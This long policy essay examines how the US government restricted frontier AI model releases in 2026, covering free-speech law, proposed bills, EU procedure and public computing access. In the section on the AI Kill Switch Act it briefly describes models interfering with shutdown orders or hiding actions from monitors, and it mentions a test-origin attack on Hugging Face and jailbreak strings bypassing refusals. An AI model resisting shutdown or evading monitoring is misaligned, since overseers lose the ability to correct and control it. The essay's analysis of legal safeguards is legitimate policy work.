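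Competition between developers is an imperfect check. It let the Pentagon replace Anthropic with OpenAI, which weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal. But it also let people switch to another company's model when a Commerce Department order took Fable 5 away in June. If every frontier model came from one project, the same order could leave them with no comparable model.

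## Legal limits on government control of releases

Courts can stop officials from unlawfully restricting a model, but American courts have ruled on very little of what the government did to control AI releases in 2026. No judge decided whether the June order against Fable 5 was legal. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so there was no order to challenge.

Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably let the government require approval before a model's release if Congress passed a law with proper safeguards. In 2026 the government restricted models without such a law.

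### The encryption cases of the 1990s

In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online. The rules required him to first register as an arms dealer and get a licence, so he sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

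In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but the court withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules and the rehearing never finished, according to a history by the news outlet SAN (2026). The case ended a few years later without a final appeals ruling. Mark and Scher leave out the withdrawal and write only that the government dropped the case before it could reach the Supreme Court.

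Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled in his case that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The ruling still stands, but it doesn't bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

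### Code, weights and answers

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the code that trains a model, because people write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it in papers and classrooms. They expect weights to get no protection, because nobody uses billions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. The 1999 Bernstein opinion gave this comparison little support even before its withdrawal, because it covered only source code and left object code undecided.

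They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design may be expressive even though a city can regulate its lift shafts and fire exits. They admit that critics could find this unconvincing, since a language model's function is to produce language. A researcher who publishes altered weights to show how a model stores facts would have a better free-speech claim than a company selling access, because other researchers would study those weights to understand the finding.

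Even if model weights counted as speech, courts could still uphold limits on releasing them. Since the 1990s, courts have often let officials regulate software for what it does. In 2008, for example, a judge upheld the indictment of an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although the engineer argued that code is speech.

For most users, the important question is whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech, without giving the model any rights. Readers also have First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. An American user could argue that the government similarly interferes with the right to read when it takes a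 model offline.

The free-speech argument would have been fairly weak in June, because people could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. It would be stronger if officials restricted every comparable model, or restricted one because of its political answers. Nobody has tested it. SAN reports that Legion made no free-speech claim in its lawsuit over the June order.

Officials may not punish a company for criticising them, so a developer may have a better free-speech claim that doesn't depend on the legal status of weights. Anthropic made that claim against the Pentagon, and succeeded in one court but failed in another. A company could make the same claim against an order targeting its model, but it would have to prove that the government meant to punish its criticism.

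### Restrictions before release

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it reaches anyone. Under a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on releasing a model's weights could become just as pointless once another developer released an equivalent.

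Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system, but if it restricts speech, they look for certain safeguards. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. They assumed an approval system would include these safeguards, but the process OpenAI went through for GPT-5.6 lacked all of them except, arguably, a prompt decision. The June order was at least a formal decision that Anthropic could have challenged.

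Judges also examine a restriction more closely if it targets the content of speech. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons probably does, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that those groups were about to attack.

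The June order was much broader than such a rule. It barred a foreign novelist living in California from using Fable 5 to write a love story, as well as barring a foreign hacker from using it to write an exploit. If a judge had treated the order as a restriction on speech, the government would have struggled to justify that breadth. Foreigners outside the US generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so they couldn't have challenged the order on that ground.

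Mark and Scher also worried in 2025 that courts would find the danger too speculative, since AI's destructive potential had not yet been demonstrated. AISI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face have greatly weakened that objection. But evidence that some models are dangerous doesn't justify restricting a particular one, and Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do the same things that had worried officials about Fable 5.

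### Authority, reasons and equal treatment

A federal agency can use only the powers that Congress has given it. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing system would need a new statute. The June order relied on existing export law, whose application to remote use is doubtful. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to require a licence.

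The Administrative Procedure Act normally gives the public a chance to comment on new rules and lets courts cancel decisions that are arbitrary or badly reasoned. Mark and Scher feared that such procedures would be too slow for AI. The Commerce Department avoided the delay in June because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from both public comment and this kind of court review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are usually harder to win than a complaint about poor reasoning.

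The Constitution also guarantees due process, which generally means notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Mark and Scher think this poses little threat to licensing, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The timing could matter because a company may have no entitlement to sell a model that officials have never approved, whereas Anthropic already had paying customers for Fable 5 when it got 90 minutes to comply.

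They also think equal-treatment challenges are unlikely to succeed, because courts usually accept any plausible reason for treating businesses differently. Restricting only Anthropic's models in June looks unfair, but officials could have pointed to the reported bypass of Fable 5.

### Informal requests and secret evidence

Courts usually review only an agency's final decisions, so officials who make a request instead can avoid review. But the Supreme Court ruled in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. OpenAI could have argued that the request about GPT-5.6 was a threat, given what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. However, a lawsuit would probably have lasted far longer than the 13-day delay, and OpenAI would soon need the same officials' cooperation on its next model.

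Users would find it even harder to challenge government pressure in court. In 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users over government pressure on platforms because they had not shown a strong enough link between that pressure and the harm they feared. The platforms also had their own reasons to remove posts. A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would face a similar problem if OpenAI called its decision voluntary.

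Secrecy weakens the other protections. If the standards and evidence are classified, a developer can't easily show that a decision was unreasonable or that a rival got better treatment. Judges can examine classified material in private, but they often defer to officials on national security. De Mooy writes that, days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

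She proposes a maximum length for each review, after which the developer could release the model by default. To take longer, officials would have to name a legal power that allowed it. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes with written reasons, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The government could keep its technical findings secret but would publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Outsiders could then at least notice if reviews became steadily longer.

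### Proposals for a limited power to block models

Days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as quoted by Rozenshtein. The order to his company included neither the outside assessment nor those protections.

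Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The official summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, lists disclosure rules and outside audits but no power to block a model. The draft would require large developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. It would also require a study of how the government pressures AI companies to limit expression, which might expose some informal requests but wouldn't forbid them.

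The draft became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that adds a power to block models. Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a different power. The table compares the two bills with the Center for American Progress's outline and with European law.

| | Center for American Progress | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk to national security | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened | Breach of duties or serious concern about systemic risk |
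| Who decides | The executive branch | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
| Time limit | Temporary, length not set | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None | None |
| Disclosure | Mandatory | Public final orders, with redactions | Notice to users and a report to Congress | Written reasons to the provider |
| Appeal | Courts, and possibly an override by Congress | Agency hearing, then a court | Petition to the Secretary, or an appeals court | EU courts |
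| Open weights | Covered | Covered, but most existing copies stay in use | Mostly outside the bill | Covered, but existing copies stay in use |

#### The FRONTIER Act

This bill defines a catastrophe by the same numbers of casualties and dollars of damage as California's SB 53. If the Secretary makes a preliminary finding that the risk of one is present or impending, the process would work like this:

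1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, that chance comes afterwards.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must produce adequate evidence. The Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
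4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.

Under the bill, a court could hear an ordinary challenge only after a final order, though constitutional claims could start earlier. If the bill had been law when Commerce acted against Anthropic on 12 June, and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the same day, the Secretary could have taken until 12 July to decide. Fable 5 actually returned on 1 July, so the whole shutdown could have ended before a court could hear an ordinary challenge. Anthropic would still have received a statement of the problem, criteria for ending the order and access to the information behind it.

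The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be a large improvement on the situation in 2026, since officials could no longer use an export letter for the same purpose. However, the clause applies only if that risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. Officials could try to avoid it by citing another reason, such as foreign military intelligence, which was among the grounds for the June order.

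An order could cover certain users or functions instead of the whole model, and the Secretary would have to lift any part that was no longer needed. An order would also cover fine-tuned and distilled versions, but would bind only the developer, related companies and people who knowingly act with them. A hospital that had independently downloaded the weights could therefore keep using them.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

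The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models that act against their operators' wishes. Its triggers include an unintended action that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a model that interferes with an order to shut it down, and a model that hides what it is doing from a monitor. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful AI system and offer it through an API or a hosted service. The bill would usually not cover a model offered as a free download, though the department could revise the definitions each year.

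The bill might have missed two of the best-known cases of 2026. One was the Fable 5 bypass, which was something people did to the model. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. The bill requires an incident to occur outside structured testing, and that attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, so it is better suited to accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

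A shutdown order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a second order. The ideal bill would probably combine this quick access to a judge with the FRONTIER Act's time limits.

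### The bills in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Lieu's office announced it in July, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), as a bill from one Democrat and one Republican. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Trahan had outlined her changes to the FRONTIER Act, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that she had not yet published the revised text. Any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the session must start again in the new Congress.

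Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. A president might also be reluctant to sign a bill that limits his own power over AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

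### How European procedure compares

The AI Act expressly gives the European Commission the power to withdraw a model, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on a broad reading of an older law. Before it acts, the Commission must give the provider its exact reasons and normally at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case, the provider can respond afterwards. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the restriction stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

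These rules gave developers clearer protection than American rules did in 2026, but the Act sets no expiry date for restrictions. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if the model's provider violates the Act. They can't contest a restriction in a similar way, and a court would usually hear their case only if the decision affected them directly and individually.

### Lawsuits and bills to halt development

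Critics of AI companies also use the courts, but to seek more restrictions. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about AI's danger to humanity. California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. This may be a serious obstacle because most of the harm these plaintiffs fear lies in the future.

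Some legislators want a similar halt. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes House and Senate bills that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP until the department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. Both bills are in committee. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI development, an outright moratorium would be harder to defend than a licensing system because it would be closer to a ban on speech.

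### Protection for users

Most of these procedures are available only to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. The bill doesn't specify who could challenge a final order in court, so a customer might try, but only after the Secretary issued one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company subject to the order could appeal. A company that wants good relations with the federal government might accept a restriction that its customers would have challenged.

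Users would still benefit from some of the safeguards without going to court. A time limit protects everyone who relies on the model, and published reasons help a business judge whether to wait or switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to tell users, as far as practicable, how an order affects them. It would also require officials writing the rules to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should have to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. A hospital that depended on a model would probably find such a fallback more useful than a right to sue months later.

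Legislators could give affected customers the right to submit evidence before officials renew an order. In June, Anthropic could explain how its safeguards worked, but Legion knew best how the shutdown was harming it. In an emergency, officials could act first and hear from customers within days, as the FRONTIER Act already allows for developers.

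## Public computing, public models and access for researchers

Time limits and appeals can shorten a restriction, but they do little for people who could never afford a model or get approval to use it. Governments, universities and companies run programmes for some of these people, and none requires releasing every model to everyone.

| Programme | Who pays | Who qualifies | What they receive | Remaining safety limit |
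|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national research resource | Federal agencies and partner companies | US researchers, by application | Computing time, data, credits for hosted models | Providers' safeguards on hosted models |
| European AI Factories | The EU and member states | European researchers and companies, by application | Time on supercomputers | Review of each project |
| Apertus, a Swiss model | Swiss public institutions | Anyone | Weights, code and a guide to the training data | Modest ability, but no control after download |
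| OpenAI's subsidy for essential services | OpenAI | Approved utilities, banks, local governments and others | Cheaper security models, training and support | Vetting, and the limits of each tier |
| Research safe harbour (a proposal) | Developers, who must handle the reports | Anyone who tests in good faith | Protection from lawsuits and account bans | Rules on methods and publication |

### Shared public computing

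The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). GovExec (2026) reports that it was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent. According to NSF, it has supported over 800 research projects with help from more than 25 private partners. UCR Research Computing's guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, says the pilot supports jobs that need hundreds of Nvidia chips and provides access to unusual hardware and credits for hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers pay nothing, and they can start with a small allocation to test their code.

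The permanent version of NAIRR has little money of its own so far. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center won $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, to set up and run an operations centre, according to Bruch (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that none of the money can pay for research or new machines. NAIRR therefore still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute.

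Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals the capacity of about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips. (If it refers to the more precise arithmetic used in scientific simulations, the AI capacity would be several times larger.) About 900 teams have used NAIRR since 2024. If they all ran jobs at once and split 3,800 chips equally, each would have about four, half the number needed to run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B.

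The time a training run takes is roughly:

T = C / (n × s × u)

C is the training computation, n the number of chips, s the speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves. The table assumes H100-class chips, with s at 10¹⁵ operations per second and u at 40%. It compares NAIRR with JUPITER, a German machine in Europe's shared network, and with a company that has 100,000 chips.

| | Chips | Time to train Apertus (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to train a leading model (10²⁷ FLOP) |
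|---|---|---|---|
| All of NAIRR | 3,800 | 48 days | 21 years |
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 8 days | 3.3 years |
| Company | 100,000 | 2 days | 9.5 months |

No single project gets a whole public facility, and NAIRR's machines are spread over many sites, so the real gap is wider. But most academics want to run existing models, modify them and study their internals rather than train a frontier model, and a few dozen chips are enough for much of that work.

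In Europe, the EU and its member states jointly fund supercomputers and "AI Factories", centres that help start-ups and researchers use them. Small companies can apply for free computing time, enough to adapt a model or train a modest one. The European Commission also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which would match the company in the table.

California's SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing platform that would preferably sit within the University of California, but the state has no machines for it. A 14-member consortium must send the legislature a framework by 1 January 2027, including the cost, possible funding and rules for use, according to the text on CounselStack. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the consortium can't form until legislators provide money. The State of California's official register, *Report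 Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, lists the deadline but no filed report.

### Apertus and the cost of a public model

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and honoured website owners' requests to exclude their pages. Anyone can download the weights, the training code and the instructions for rebuilding the data. People without suitable hardware can use hosted versions.

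By the usual formula, training the larger version of Apertus took 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 160 times less than a leading model of 2026. On general-knowledge tests it was roughly level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was over a year old by then and had never been at the frontier. Apertus therefore trailed the best closed models by well over a year at launch, and perhaps by two. The best Chinese open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months. Since their weights are just as easy to download, most of the extra lag probably comes from Switzerland's smaller budget and stricter selection of training data.

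The lag matters little for many purposes. A canton that wants to translate letters into Romansh may be better off with a model it can inspect and keep. Apertus is also one of the few capable models whose training data outsiders can study.

### Why few models count as public goods

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study from July 2026, examines how an AI system could qualify as a "digital public good". A UN-backed alliance grants this label under a standard with nine requirements, including an open licence, privacy protection and design that avoids harm. The study draws on 20 interviews and 37 survey responses. It reports that as of 2025 the alliance had found no AI system that fully met the standard, though a few were close.

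One obstacle is that developers often can't publish their training data because it contains personal or copyrighted material, and sometimes they don't know exactly where it came from. Another is that a licence can't prevent harm by people who later modify the model. The paperwork that might reassure an assessor, such as risk assessments and estimates of carbon emissions, burdens small teams most. A free model is of little use to people who lack computing power, data in their own language or staff who can check its answers.

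On average, respondents rated the importance of "freely accessible" at 4.70 out of 5 and "free of charge" at 4.03, but those in countries less prepared for AI cared significantly more about price. With only 37 responses, the regional averages are based on very few people. Still, the pattern matches what Stinckwich and colleagues heard in interviews. They recommend a strategy for public-interest computing that covers running models as well as building them.

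The interviewees also disagreed about what "public" should mean. A policymaker from a developing country wanted something like a water supply, which the government provides and guarantees to everyone. A developer from a richer country insisted that anyone should be able to use or change the model without permission. In practice, the policymaker was asking for hosted access run by the state, and the developer was asking for open weights. The choice between them also affects safety.

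### Access to the models that matter most

A government that restricts a frontier model could argue that NAIRR or Apertus makes up for the lost access. That is a fair argument for everyday use, and some research on open models also applies to closed ones. In 2023, researchers in the United States used open models to devise strings of text that bypassed the refusals of ChatGPT and other closed models. But nobody could have learned from Apertus that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network. To find that out, AISI needed access to Astra itself, with its safeguards off. A defender who has only Apertus would also struggle to find the flaws that an attacker with a far stronger model would find.

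Outside researchers therefore need some access to the restricted models. Many providers' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what safety testers do, so testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. NAIRR's credits pay for the requests but don't change those terms. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, or suspend their accounts. Universities or another independent body could vet the testers, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

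US law only partly protects researchers who test AI models. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but testing a model for racial bias or dangerous medical advice may not count as security research. In 2024, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI. It concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control.

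A safe harbour costs the public nothing and delays no release, but a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Sensible conditions would limit how much dangerous material a tester may produce, forbid accessing other people's data, and require a private report to the developer before publication. Longpre and colleagues later proposed a standard form for such reports and a centre to pass them on to other developers, since a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on others. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades.

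To evaluate a model seriously, testers may also need a version without safeguards, a way to retrain the model or a view of its internal activity. RUSI expects testers to need more access as models become more sophisticated, but developers are reluctant to give that access to the EU's AI Office because it also regulates them. One compromise is for testers to work on the developer's machines, which protects the weights but lets the company watch the test.

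### Hospitals, small banks and local utilities

Executive Order 14409, the June order on pre-release review, also gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives and guidance to "facilitate access" to security tools for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The text in the Federal Register includes the strongest models only "where appropriate" and makes everything subject to available funds. A day after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director promised access to AI platforms within the week, but for federal partners, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026).

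What has reached small operators through the government since then looks like two six-month pilots:

- Project Watershed 250 started in Texas on 31 August and offers water utilities free help. SC Media's *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas* names Microsoft, Reflection AI, Palo Alto Networks and Dragos as suppliers. The announcement did not specify how many utilities would join, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*.
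- Project Lifeline 250 started in South Carolina on 26 October and offers rural hospitals stronger network defences and backup technology. MeriTalk's *ONCD Launches 6-Month Rural Hospital Cyber Pilot in South Carolina* lists Cisco, Cyera, Microsoft, Trellix and Zscaler.

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The pilots may well be useful, since a rural hospital probably needs working backups more than it needs Mythos. But they fall far short of general access to frontier models, and the clause has not yet been carried out for most of the country.

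OpenAI has promised more than the government has. On 3 September, it announced $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company aims for defenders to use the money within six months, with priority for water systems and electricity operators, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. Split equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the US alone, the $1 billion would come to $20,000 each. A week later, OpenAI announced that every verified government body can also have Daybreak Blue at half price. But Daybreak Red, which is far better for testing whether an attack works, stays at full price.

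An October alliance between OpenAI and the community banks' trade association offers eligible members subsidised access and training, according to Business News This Week's *ICBA, OpenAI Announce Strategic Alliance to Bring Frontier AI Cybersecurity Capabilities*. All of this support is at OpenAI's discretion, and its form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. The amount of credits pledged also doesn't show how many hospitals are protected, and the credits cost OpenAI less than the headline figure if it values them at retail prices.

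Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than money. In May, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and large banks were finding hundreds to thousands of low-to-moderate flaws with it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). If a small bank used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens to scan its systems, it would pay $3,750. If the scan found 1,000 flaws and each took an hour to check and fix, the work would take one person about half a year. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast noted in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) that many organisations can't validate findings and install patches at scale.

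That favours providing staff to help over providing tokens. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC, a body that shares threat information among public agencies, gives a first group of water and public-sector defenders both access and hands-on help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*. The large banks were also passing their findings to smaller ones. A small bank that receives a warning and a patch gets most of the protection without using the model, which leaves one less account for an intruder to steal. This is a real risk, because in April Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, according to iAfrica's *Banks Brace for Wave of AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

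### Access between countries

At that time several US banks had access to Mythos, but no bank in Australia, Britain or the rest of Europe did. Anthropic widened the programme in June, and ten days later the export order showed that the US government could cut off any foreign user.

States without frontier developers mostly ask for computing power, training and models that work in their own languages. The UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 committed countries to develop and share safe open AI models by 2030. The declaration from the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on wide access and endorsed a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The charter is voluntary, and no government with frontier developers promised in it to keep a model available. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in June, days after the shutdown, but RUSI found that the meeting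 produced nothing conclusive.

Some governments are building their own models. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT for Latin America in February, and a British industry group including BAE Systems plans what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model. RUSI doubts that full independence is achievable. For example, Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so it relies on a foreign developer for new versions, though nobody can withdraw the version it already has.

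Buying AI services from two companies protects a country less if both answer to the same government, because one order could cut off both. If each supplier had an independent 5% chance of cutting off service in a given year, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. If the cutoff came from a government order covering both, that chance could be close to 5%. To reduce this risk, the country needs a second supplier under another government or a model it holds itself.

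Promises by companies also have limits. Microsoft has committed to going to court if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe, but a court could easily take longer to rule than the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable. Washington could do more by publishing an exemption for allied hospitals, utilities and safety institutes before the next emergency, although a future president could revoke it. Drafting one is possible, since the Commerce Department wrote a narrower exemption for trusted partners two weeks into the June shutdown.

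The cheapest protection against losing access to a model is a tested fallback, an open-weight model that a country's essential services already know how to run on domestic computers. It would be weaker than the model it replaced. The experience of developers who lost access to Fable 5 in June suggests that ordinary work would survive the switch fairly well, but a security team responding to an attack could not count on that.
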